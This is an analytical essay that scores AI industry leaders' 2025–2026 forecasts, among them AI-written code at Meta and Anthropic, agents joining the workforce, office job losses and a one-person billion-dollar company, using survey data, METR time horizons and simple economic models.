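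Meta doesn't appear to have published AI's share of the code in these projects. Smith's *Meta Mandates 65-80% AI-Generated Code by Mid-2026, Zuckerberg Returns to Lab* reported an internal requirement that AI write 65% to 80% of developers' code by mid-2026. The article is labeled as AI-generated, and a requirement wouldn't show how much code AI actually wrote. On a later earnings call, Zuckerberg credited AI with speeding up software development and pointed to new apps such as Instagram Instants. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* noted that the company gave no figures for the gain.

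At a staff meeting in July 2026, three months before the deadline, Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He also said that Meta's new structure, which had involved large layoffs, had not yet produced the intended results, and that he expected bigger benefits from AI spending within three to six months. Mediafax's *Probleme la Meta după pariul de miliarde pe IA* reported the remarks, citing Reuters.

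Meta did at least build the kind of tool he had described. In the third quarter of 2026 it announced Muse Code, an agent that plans changes to software, writes the code and tests it (Globes' *מטא מכה את התחזיות* (2026)). Globes also describes a Meta plan called Project OT, which Reuters first reported. It included scenarios for cutting up to 60% of the staff on some teams and leaving small groups of people to supervise agents. Meta backed away from the plan because of investors' doubts, employees' resistance and the limits of the technology.

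Meta (2026) nevertheless reported 66,775 employees on 30 September, 15% fewer than a year earlier. That figure covers all staff, and Meta is spending up to $145 billion a year on equipment, which gives it other reasons to save on salaries. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much engineering AI was doing.

The charitable reading requires only that AI wrote most of the lines in Meta's agent and model projects by late October 2026. It probably did, since Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May and comparable tools were widely available. The strict reading also requires the quality that Zuckerberg described, and his own remark in July suggests that AI fell short of it. *2025 in AI predictions* lists the claim under 2026, but both conclusions are tentative, and only Meta has the numbers to settle the question.

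### Amodei's six to twelve months

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei made a prediction that went beyond writing lines of code. After saying "I think, I don't know", he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from models doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". These quotations are from the Forum's transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software.

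Most of those qualifications disappeared within a day. The headline of *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months* (Haider, 2026) changed doing engineers' work to replacing engineers. It also presented "I Don't Write Any Code Anymore" as Amodei's statement about himself, though he was repeating what some of his engineers had told him. The article includes a version of the forecast that omits "most, maybe" and has models doing "all" of the work.

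The range runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027, so the claim is still open, with 47 days to go. Soon after Davos, Amodei gave Patel a longer estimate, saying models would handle end-to-end coding in "one or two years". He may have meant the whole job there and only most of it at Davos. Either way, the longer estimate doesn't extend the Davos deadline.

This claim is a step in Amodei's argument for his AGI date. He told the Davos audience that models good at coding and AI research would help build the next generation of models, which would speed up development. He could easily see the rest taking a few years and found it very hard to see it taking longer. Demis Hassabis, on the same stage, agreed that coding was among the easier things to automate, partly because a machine can check the result. He thought natural science would be much harder, since testing a new compound or a physical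 prediction may require an experiment.

METR's time horizons ought to be the best outside test, but its current tasks can't reliably measure the newest models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the measurements become unreliable at about the task length where they would begin to show whether a model can do an engineer's job. A 50% success rate is also far too low for a model to do the work unattended.

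Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. If that share grew in a straight line, it would reach about 47% in January 2027, just short of a majority. Growth may well be faster than that, and Claude's share of ordinary engineering is probably higher than its share of research. But Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

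Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 customers between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session. On average, people still made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had around four exchanges, and Claude took about ten actions after each instruction.

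Users who knew more about the subject got more out of each instruction. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. (Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests, so these figures understate how often the tool worked.) The study excludes automated sessions, where Claude presumably decides more, and it ends three months before the period Amodei's prediction covers. Still, doing an engineer's work end to end includes choosing what to build, and in April customers were mostly doing that themselves.

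On the charitable reading, the claim will come true if Claude does more than half of engineers' tasks at Anthropic by 20 January, which looks quite possible. The strict reading requires AI to do most of the work of software engineers in general, and nothing published so far suggests it is close to that.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Another way to judge how much of the job AI has taken over is to look at how much more engineers and researchers get done. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic meant for a researcher's total output. The assumptions and conclusion are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

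He began with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta} \, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here *Y* is the value of a researcher's output, *q*ₙ the amount of code, *q*ₒ the amount of everything else (thinking, experiments, communication), and *β* the share of working time spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor of *M* and the rest stays the same, output grows by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. If *M* = 8 and *β* = ½, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

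This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. It might not, for example if every new program needs an experiment that takes just as long as before. Kwa therefore tried a more general function, in which *σ* measures how easily code substitutes for other work and *g* is the speedup per hour of coding. The uplift *U*, the factor by which total output grows, then follows from

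$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

Because *M* is known to be 8, each value of *σ* determines both the speedup and the uplift.

| How easily code replaces other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (*σ* = 0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
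| Easily (*σ* = 3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on it, so only a huge speedup could have produced eight times as much code, and that speedup frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speedup explains the increase.

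The estimate depends much more on whether the new code is as good as the old. If AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers' completed code was 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they were allowed to use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, reduces it to 4.4 and the uplift to around 2. Researchers may also be producing things they barely need because it has become easy and fun. Kwa's examples from METR's own staff include a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks.

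Kwa settled on about 2.5. The median estimate in a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff was 4, but people are bad at estimating this. The developers in METR's experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

The 2.5 is equivalent to roughly 60% on Amodei's scale. Someone who gets 2.5 times as much done spends 40% as long on each piece of work, so AI saves 60% of the time. If AI did 90% of the tasks and supervising it took no time, output would be ten times as high. By this measure, AI was saving Anthropic's researchers more than half their time in the spring of 2026, but well under 90%. Kwa counted only the gain from coding, so the true saving could be larger.

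Outside the AI companies, the extra code has had less effect. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Months earlier, Patel had told Amodei that he saw no renaissance of new software. Amodei answered that large companies need time to adopt any tool because of legal checks, security permissions and old programs that need rewriting. That may explain why many firms have gained little so far, but it explains Demirer and colleagues' result less well, because the developers they studied were already producing much more code. Their delays must come mostly from testing the code, fitting it into a product and deciding whether it is worth releasing, and an AI that did an engineer's work end to end would have to do much of that too.

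## Altman, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce this year

On 5 January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI made a broader prediction than the ones about programming. He wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they may "materially change the output of companies" (Altman, 2025). He was much firmer in the sentence before, where he wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Nobody outside OpenAI could check that claim, but other companies would be able to see whether the prediction about agents had come true by 31 December 2025.

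### Altman's wording

Altman wrote "may see" without giving a probability, so no outcome could have refuted the literal claim. But he began the sentence with "We believe", which suggests he thought it was more than merely possible.

Because Altman wrote "the first", only a few agents need to start work for his prediction to come true. That was nearly the case already. *Virtual employees could join the workforce in 2025* (Milmo, 2025) reported that Microsoft had announced agents that carry out tasks on their own, and that the consulting firm McKinsey was among the early adopters.

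Altman put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, so he didn't mean it quite literally. The phrase still suggests hiring an employee, who can handle a range of assignments without constant supervision, more than installing a program.

"Materially change the output of companies" is the most demanding part of the prediction. In accounting, a change is material if it is large enough to matter to an investor, and auditors often use about 5% of profit as a starting point. But Altman said output, so a company that produced more and earned the same would count. He didn't say how many companies he meant. The agents also have to both join the workforce and change output, which is less likely than either alone.

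The press mostly reported a bolder version of the prediction. A subheading in VentureBeat (2025) changed "may" to "will", and the article said companies could soon "augment or even replace" staff. Milmo wrote that virtual employees could transform how companies work.

Five weeks later, in another post, *Three Observations*, Altman made a more modest forecast, writing that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". He imagined a software engineering agent that could handle most tasks of up to a couple of days, with a lot of human supervision, and he expected people to spend 2025 mostly as they had spent 2024. This doesn't change what he predicted in January, but it suggests that he never expected an upheaval within the year.

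### Restaurant bookings and junior employees

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave more concrete examples at Davos on 21 January. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reports him saying that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". He mentioned filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and added, "We're going to be able to do that, no question". Some later accounts say he promised hotel bookings. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) reports that in March he told a conference in Las Vegas that users could have ChatGPT "go off and do a bunch of work".

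Two days after Weil spoke at Davos, OpenAI released a preview of Operator, its first agent, which carried out tasks in a web browser. Weil's claim was therefore largely a company target for a product OpenAI was about to release, and on a charitable reading he was right almost at once. But Axios (2025) wrote that the demonstrations showed only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries. An agent could do such tasks perfectly all year without changing any company's output, so Weil's success doesn't show whether Altman's forecast was right.

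By the summer, Altman was talking as if the agents had arrived. At a conference on 2 June, he described people whose job was now to assign work to a set of agents, check the quality and give feedback, which he said sounded like working with "a team of still relatively junior employees" (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI Agents Are Like a Team*). In a longer excerpt in Cloud Wars, he said "that's here today" but "not evenly distributed yet". He also compared AI to "an intern that can work for a couple of hours" (Fore, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs*). A week later he wrote on his blog that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", and the only work he named was writing code.

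The "couple of hours" was reasonable for software, going by METR's time horizons for late 2025, but those horizons assume that agents fail half the time, which few managers would accept from an intern. The comparison with junior employees is weaker evidence, because Altman was repeating what he had heard from companies building agents, at an event where he had an incentive to share good news.

### Newport and Karpathy

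A year after Altman's post, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the forecast a failure in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* He argued that no work outside programming had an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and that the general products fell "laughably short" of taking over major parts of people's jobs. In his best-known example, ChatGPT Agent, a successor to Operator, spent fourteen minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website and failed.

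This failure is significant because the task was so easy, though one run is little evidence of how often an agent fails. Choosing from a menu is part of filling out a form, and Weil had said there was "no question" that ChatGPT would fill out forms.

Newport's argument has two weak points. He writes that coding agents had become impressive "in previous years", but Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex agent followed that spring, so their success belongs to the year Altman was talking about. Agents also made some progress outside programming. McKinsey's survey that summer found that companies most often used them in IT, for example to run service desks, and in knowledge management, for long research tasks. One of Newport's readers summarized the year more fairly, commenting that he had expected 2025 to be the year of AI agents but it had been the year of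 coding agents.

Newport also cited Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said that this was the "Decade of the Agent" and that the industry had been predicting too much. The remark comes from Patel's October 2025 interview with him, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy compared an agent to an employee or intern one might hire. By that standard, he said, the agents of 2025 "just don't work" because they lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. In OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he now thinks the attempt came far too early, before there were language models to build on.

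Earlier in the interview, Karpathy had called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. Even in programming, though, he found that they wrote routine code well but kept misunderstanding the code he had written for nanochat, his own unusual project.

He told Patel that his estimate of a decade rests on intuition from about 15 years in the field, and it has little bearing on what happened in 2025. His description of that year's products is better evidence. He thought nobody would hire the agents as interns, which conflicts with Altman's June remark that they were already like interns.

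The programmer Simon Willison noticed that much of this disagreement was about definitions. Willison (2025) agreed that agents able to replace a person and learn on the job were "definitely" not coming in 2025, but said that coding agents that were very good at using tools "are here already". Altman can't easily defend his prediction with the narrower definition, because he chose to compare agents with a workforce.

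### Evidence from companies

Coding agents are the best evidence that Altman was right. By the second half of 2025, programmers were paying for them and using them every day, and Meta reported that they had raised output per engineer by 30%.

Outside programming, the reported successes were mostly on single tasks. McKinsey, for example, built an agent that watches an email address for project proposals from potential clients. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) reports that the agent cut review time from 20 days to two, with a person checking the results. This greatly sped up one process but probably made little difference to how much consulting McKinsey sold. Coacci also cites a finding by the research firm Gartner that half of the organizations planning large cuts to customer service staff by 2027 were giving up those plans.

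The broadest data come from McKinsey's yearly surveys. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,993 people between 25 June and 29 July 2025. Of these, 23% said their organization was "scaling" an agent, meaning it was extending the agent's use within at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Another 39% said their organization was experimenting with agents. Most of those scaling agents were doing so in only one or two functions, and no more than 10% of respondents reported scaling them in any single function.

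The following year's survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in May and June 2026, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller companies, the share stayed at about 22%.

But the share of respondents reporting any profit from AI didn't rise. In 2026, 37% said AI had contributed at all to their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and tax), compared with 39% in the 2025 report. McKinsey treats the two figures as the same. In both years, about 6% attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and also called its value significant.

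The question about earnings covers all AI, including chatbots, which companies use far more widely than agents, so the share of companies with a gain from agents alone must be lower than 37%. But the question leaves out companies that produced more without earning more, perhaps because the tools were expensive or because they passed the savings on to customers. About a fifth of respondents in 2026 said running costs were limiting their use of AI.

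All these figures are respondents' own impressions of their employers. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if readers conclude that the technology is valuable and hard to use well.

### Three tests at the end of 2025

A bet on Altman's forecast in January 2025 would have needed a rule for settling it. A reasonable rule is that by 31 December agents must be past the pilot stage and must have changed output by at least 5%, auditors' rough threshold for materiality. The rule must also specify which companies have to meet it, and the forecast leaves at least three choices open. Requiring a quarter of companies to meet it is arbitrary, but generous, and makes some allowance for the words "the first" in the forecast.

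| Who has to meet the rule | Agents past the pilot stage | Output changed by 5% | Verdict at 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one company | Yes | Yes, for engineering at Meta | Hit |
| A quarter of software companies | Probably | Unclear | Unresolved |
| A quarter of large companies across sectors | Yes | Very probably not | Miss |

Meta passes the first test if its engineers' output counts as the company's output. The 30% is Meta's own figure, and the company didn't explain how it measured output, but Meta would still pass if the true number were much lower. Meta published the figure four weeks after the deadline, but it describes 2025, so it still counts.

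The closest figure for software companies comes from McKinsey's 2025 survey, in which 24% of technology industry respondents said their organization was using agents in software engineering at scale. That was the highest share for any combination of industry and function (McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* describes the chart). If it then grew at the same rate as the share of large companies scaling agents, it was about 30% by the end of December. These figures only approximate the share for software companies, because the technology industry also includes hardware makers.

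The effect on output is harder to judge. METR's experiment in which AI slowed developers down used tools that were out of date by December. Respondents to Singla and colleagues' survey most often reported lower costs from AI in software engineering, manufacturing and IT. Demirer and colleagues found more software releases but no matching rise in downloads. Altman's prediction may well have come true for software companies if releases count as output, but probably not if only software that people use counts.

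Large companies meet the first half of the rule. The share scaling agents was already 27% in July 2025, and linear interpolation between the two surveys puts it at about 34% at the end of the year. But Singla and colleagues found that most of the 39% of respondents who saw any effect on EBIT put it below 5%. At most a fifth of all respondents could therefore have seen a 5% effect from all kinds of AI, and fewer could have seen one from agents alone. The share may have been somewhat higher at large companies, and output may have risen in places where profits didn't. Still, it is unlikely that a quarter of large companies owed a 5% change in output to agents, since hardly any were using agents widely in more than one or two functions.

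These verdicts depend on the thresholds. If the rule had counted any effect on output, however small, the third test would have been close. If it had required half of large companies instead of a quarter, even the first half would have failed.

### The year of agents, again

Other forecasts slipped too. In January 2026, a journalist wrote from Davos that "this will actually be the year of agentic AI", in a report reproduced in OODA Loop's *CEOs at Davos are buying into the agentic AI hype*. Bill McDermott, the head of the software company ServiceNow, said there that he was already using agents to automate his IT department and had moved the staff to other work. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, promised Axios that within a year assistants would be "constantly running in the background, getting things done for us across the web". That is close to what Weil had promised for 2025.

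The same Axios article offers two reasons for the delay. Companies had been hesitant to give much work to models that still made mistakes, and office work is harder to hand over than programming. Aaron Levie, who runs the file storage company Box, called office work "10 times messier". Code is text in separate pieces, and programmers already routinely check each other's changes, whereas a sales contract may depend on a phone call that nobody wrote down.

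The evidence for the first test became much stronger in 2026, as agents took over most of the coding at Anthropic. Coding agents also began to change what other companies make for themselves. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 31% of respondents at large companies said their organization was scaling such agents, and 32% of all respondents said theirs had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own. But large companies in general were no closer to meeting the second half of the rule in June 2026 than a year before, since the share reporting an effect on earnings hadn't changed. June 2026 was 17 months after Altman made his forecast for the next 12, so the slip factor is at least 1.4.

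### The test an ordinary reader would have chosen

Someone reading Altman's post in January 2025 would most naturally have chosen the third test, and hardly anyone would have thought he meant only engineers at one company. He wrote "companies" without naming an industry. At the time, executives had tried many AI pilots and found "companywide value elusive", as Axios' *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value* (2025) put it. A forecast that agents would materially change companies' output sounded like an answer to that complaint. An Axios newsletter from the same week quoted Altman's sentence next to a remark by Marc Benioff of Salesforce that today's chief executives would be the last to manage only human beings.

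Testing the prediction only on software companies narrows it in a way Altman didn't. He singled out software engineering agents as particularly important, but only in the February post.

The forecast was wrong on a strict reading and right on a charitable one. The strict verdict is less certain than the one on Amodei's 90% of code, because Altman's forecast was about "the first" agents. A few companies in each of several industries might be enough to fulfill it, and the 6% of respondents who reported large gains from AI may include that many. McKinsey didn't ask how much of those gains came from agents.

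## Forecasts of lost office jobs and a one-person billion-dollar company

Company heads have also predicted that AI will eliminate office jobs, but these predictions are hard to score, mainly because of how they were stated. Altman expected AI to have eliminated more office jobs by now, but he never published a date. Amodei gave a range of years that runs to 2030. Suleyman said that AI would automate most office tasks by August 2027. Amodei also predicted that at least one one-person billion-dollar company would exist by the end of 2026.

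### Altman's retraction

On 26 May 2026, Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now than has actually happened" and was "delighted to be wrong". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, also quotes him calling OpenAI's technological predictions from the launch of ChatGPT "roughly right" and its social and economic ones "pretty wrong".

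Altman's earlier statements were alarming but vague about timing. IBTimes UK's *'I'm Delighted to Be Wrong'* reports that he suggested AI could replace "30 to 40%" of work tasks "in the not too ...", starting with customer support. In 2025 he also warned that many jobs would disappear completely, according to Tencent Technology (2026) in an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. None of these statements could have been shown to be wrong in May 2026, and the only evidence that he had expected bigger losses by then is his own word.

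Altman retracted less than the headlines implied. He admitted he had been wrong about the pace so far and no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about, but he defended having raised the risk and added that "it still may" happen. Eleven weeks earlier, he had told a conference in Washington that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He also complained there that almost every company making layoffs blamed AI, "whether or not it really is about AI".

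Altman cited no employment figures in Sydney. His explanation was that many jobs have a "human part" AI can't replace. For example, he had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, introducing itself as "Sam's AI", but went back to writing some of the replies himself because people care about dealing with people. This explains why a chief executive still writes to his colleagues better than it explains why companies kept their junior staff, since few people care whether a person formatted a spreadsheet. The unreliability of agents outside programming was probably a bigger reason companies kept them.

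Altman also had a commercial reason to sound reassuring, because OpenAI was then preparing to file for a stock market listing. Several company heads changed their tone at about the same time, which Tencent Technology attributes partly to such listing plans, public hostility to AI and the absence of mass job losses in the employment data.

### Half of entry-level office jobs by 2030

Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. When the journalist Alex Kantrowitz reminded him of the job-loss claim that July, Amodei didn't dispute it. He said Anthropic had a duty to warn the world, but that effects on society were harder to predict than the technology, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He also saw a 20% to 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years,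 in which case his warnings would look "totally silly". He therefore can't have put the chance of the job losses much above 75% or 80%, and his use of "could" suggests he put it lower.

The range ends in late May 2030, so the claim can't be proved false before then, though it could come true sooner. A year without the losses is still weak evidence against it. Suppose that "could" meant 50%, spread evenly over the period from one to five years after the statement. By 4 December 2026 an eighth of that period has passed, so Amodei's forecast would have implied about a 6% chance that the losses had already happened. Because they haven't, his 50% falls to about 47%, and he scores only 0.09 bits worse than somebody who had ruled the losses out. If they still haven't happened by December 2028, the 50% will have fallen to 27%.

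This calculation treats the losses as a single event. Jobs would more likely disappear gradually, so the forecast can be checked before its deadline. The table shows what share of entry-level office jobs would have to be gone by each date for the total to reach half on the last possible day.

| Path of job losses | 4 December 2026 | End of May 2028 | End of May 2029 | End of May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
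| The same number each year | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Total doubles every year | 4.4% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Total doubles every six months | 0.4% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 50% |

The steady path already looks wrong. Tencent Technology cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had eliminated about 16,000 jobs a month, net of new ones, over the previous year, with young and entry-level workers hit hardest. If the United States has ten million entry-level office jobs and every lost job was one of them, eighteen months at that rate would remove 2.9% of them, far below the 15% that the steady path implies.

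The bottom row fits Amodei's own reasoning. He told Kantrowitz that something that doubles every six months looks only one-sixteenth complete two years before it happens. On that path, the job losses would barely appear in employment figures until 2028. But if less than an eighth of the jobs have gone by the end of May 2029, losses would have to more than quadruple in the final year for the forecast to come true, and it would be reasonable to call it a probable miss a year early.

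Rising entry-level employment at the companies that use AI most would be earlier evidence against the forecast, because the losses should appear there first. Some signs of this come from two data firms, Ramp and Revelio Labs, which tracked nearly 22,000 American companies and found that total staff grew by 10.2% at those spending the most on AI. However, growing companies tend to buy more of everything, and a company could join the top group by spending just over $30 a month per employee, about the price of one chatbot subscription.

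Amodei has changed his emphasis without withdrawing his forecast. In May 2026, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he argued that even if AI automated 90% of a workflow, the remaining 10% would create new demand for labor and make each person several times as productive. That is a good argument against his forecast. In June he wrote that he had meant to help policymakers prepare and had never wanted to be a prophet of doom, though he still saw a risk of lasting unemployment. The forecast is partly a warning about what could happen if policymakers don't act, but so far no policy has been large enough to explain why job losses are small.

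### Suleyman on most office tasks

Suleyman set a much shorter deadline. In an interview that the Financial Times published on 11 February 2026, he said that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". Speaking of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Futurism called this "extremely questionable". The range runs from 11 February to 11 August 2027, so eight months remain.

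He was talking about tasks, but Fortune (2026) turned this into a forecast about careers, writing that in 18 months people with law degrees and MBAs would be out of luck. Automating tasks doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs. If AI took over 60% of an accounting firm's working hours, the same staff could serve two and a half times as many clients, and whether anyone lost a job would depend on how many clients wanted the service. Unemployment figures therefore can't show whether his prediction came true.

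A survey of working time could test Suleyman's forecast. On a strict reading, researchers would list the computer tasks in the four occupations he named, weight each by the hours it used to take, and calculate the share that AI now completes with nobody doing or checking the work. The forecast is right if that share is above half on 11 August 2027. Checking counts as human work because Suleyman said "fully", so a lawyer who reads and corrects an AI's draft contract has not handed over the whole task.

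On the charitable reading, which relies on his preceding sentence about performance, he predicted only that AI would be able to do most of these tasks as well as a professional, whether or not employers let it. Experts could test this by grading finished work from AI and professionals without knowing which had produced it. The tasks would have to be a fair sample of the job, including those where documents are missing or clients change their minds.

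The strict version looks very unlikely to come true. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 60% of large companies weren't yet scaling even one AI agent. Impressive results at a few law firms wouldn't be enough, because "most" has to hold across whole professions. The charitable version is still undecided, and people will probably judge him on it if the tests go well.

### One company with one employee

A single company would be enough to fulfil Amodei's other prediction. At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Mike Krieger, then the company's chief product officer, asked him when the first billion-dollar company with one employee would appear. He answered 2026, according to 宝玉's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*. Glasp's *The Three-Person Unicorn* reports that he later told journalists the probability was "probably more like 70 to 80 percent". He thought such a company was most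 likely in fields that require little dealing with human institutions, such as developer tools and proprietary trading, where a firm invests its own money.

Altman said in October 2023 that he and other chief executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Mint's *What one needs to build a tech unicorn* (2026) points out that anyone who bet on either of the following two years has lost.

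A high probability for such a claim is compatible with terrible odds for each founder. Suppose that 5,000 people are running promising companies alone, and each independently has a 1 in 3,600 chance of reaching a billion dollars within the year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3600}\right)^{5000} \approx 75\%.$$

The one-person part of the forecast is plausible. According to Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, the payments company Stripe counts thousands of solo operators with more than $1 million in revenue, and their number doubled between 2023 and 2025. But a one-person billion-dollar company would show what an exceptional founder can do with AI and reveal little about ordinary companies.

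Proving that a one-person billion-dollar company exists is also easier than proving that none does. A successful one-person trading firm, one of Amodei's examples, would not need investors and would have no reason to publish its value. In practice, a scorer has to treat the claim as false if no credible candidate has come to light by some date after the deadline.

Deciding whether a company qualifies requires rules for counting its workers and measuring its value. It is reasonable to count contractors who work mainly for the company, but not the staff of suppliers with many customers, since even a solo founder needs a bank and a cloud provider. The billion dollars should be a price that somebody has paid or offered for the company or its shares, not its annual revenue.

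| Candidate | People | Evidence on value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvi | 2 | $1.8 billion in projected 2026 revenue | Fails on headcount |
| Two-person companies that Amodei mentioned | 2 | $1 billion, according to him | Fails on headcount |
| A solo founder whom he mentioned | 1 | "several hundred million", according to him | Fails on value |
| Ben Broca's company | 1 | $30 million raised, about $10 million in expected revenue | No sign of $1 billion |
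| Base44 | 1 founder | Sold for $80 million | Fails on value |

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, comes closest to being a one-person billion-dollar company. Frey (2026), in *The One-Person Empire*, says it has ended the debate. Matthew Gallagher started the company at his home in Los Angeles in September 2024 with $20,000 and a set of AI tools. In its first full year it had $401 million in revenue and a net profit margin of 16.2%. But Frey also writes that Gallagher runs it with his brother. Doctors and pharmacists outside the company must also be prescribing and dispensing the drugs, and whether they count as part of its staff depends on who else they work for.

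It is easier to argue that Medvi is worth a billion dollars than that it is a one-person company. Its margin implies a profit of about $65 million in that first year, so a billion-dollar valuation would be about 15 times profit. If revenue reaches $1.8 billion in 2026 at the same margin, the same valuation would be only about three and a half times profit.

Bilanz's *Solo-Unicorn* (2026) gives the usual meaning of the term, a company whose only employee is its chief executive, and in June it still described such a firm as something that might soon emerge. Gallagher's company could count only under a looser reading, with him as the owner and his brother as the one employee. Amodei evidently understood his bet the usual way, because he said in May that there had been two-person companies worth $1 billion, without naming them, and still treated the bet as open. He called the seven months left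 "an eternity on the exponential", according to daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026).

Broca's company meets the one-person condition. AI answers his email, writes code and grants refunds for his 10,000 paying customers. But for the company to be worth $1 billion, investors' $30 million would have to have bought only 3% of it, at a valuation of 100 times this year's revenue.

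Investors do sometimes pay such prices, so Amodei's prediction could come true before AI had done any work for the company. Safe Superintelligence, an AI research startup, was valued at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had 16 employees, or $2 billion per employee. Its investors were paying for what a few famous researchers might discover. A lone researcher with the same reputation could reach a billion-dollar valuation in one funding round. Mint reports that new billion-dollar companies had an average of 1,128 employees in 2023 and 323 so far in 2026, and it attributes the drop more to investors' eagerness to buy in early than to AI.

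Companies that succeed also tend to stop being one-person firms. Exame's *Startups de uma pessoa só* (2026) cites figures from Carta, a company that manages share ownership, showing that solo founders make their first hire a median of 399 days after starting. A founder whose company is approaching a billion dollars can easily afford help and has a lot to lose by falling ill. Amodei himself said in May that a small team using AI to do the work of hundreds was more likely than a one-person company.

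Exame reported on 1 October that analysts considered the prediction right in direction but not yet literally true. It has another 27 days to come true, and a miss looks likely. Amodei gave a numerical range, so the prediction can be scored without the usual guess about what a hedge meant. If it misses, the middle of his range, 75%, gives him a Brier score of 0.56 and a log score 1.8 bits worse than that of a forecaster who said 10%. If a qualifying company turns up before the new year, his Brier score is 0.06 and his log score is 2.9 bits better than that forecaster's.

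## OpenAI's targets for 2026: a research intern and small discoveries

OpenAI's best-known deadline for 2026 was for something it was building itself, whereas Amodei had no control over whether a founder would build a billion-dollar company alone. On a livestream in October 2025, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

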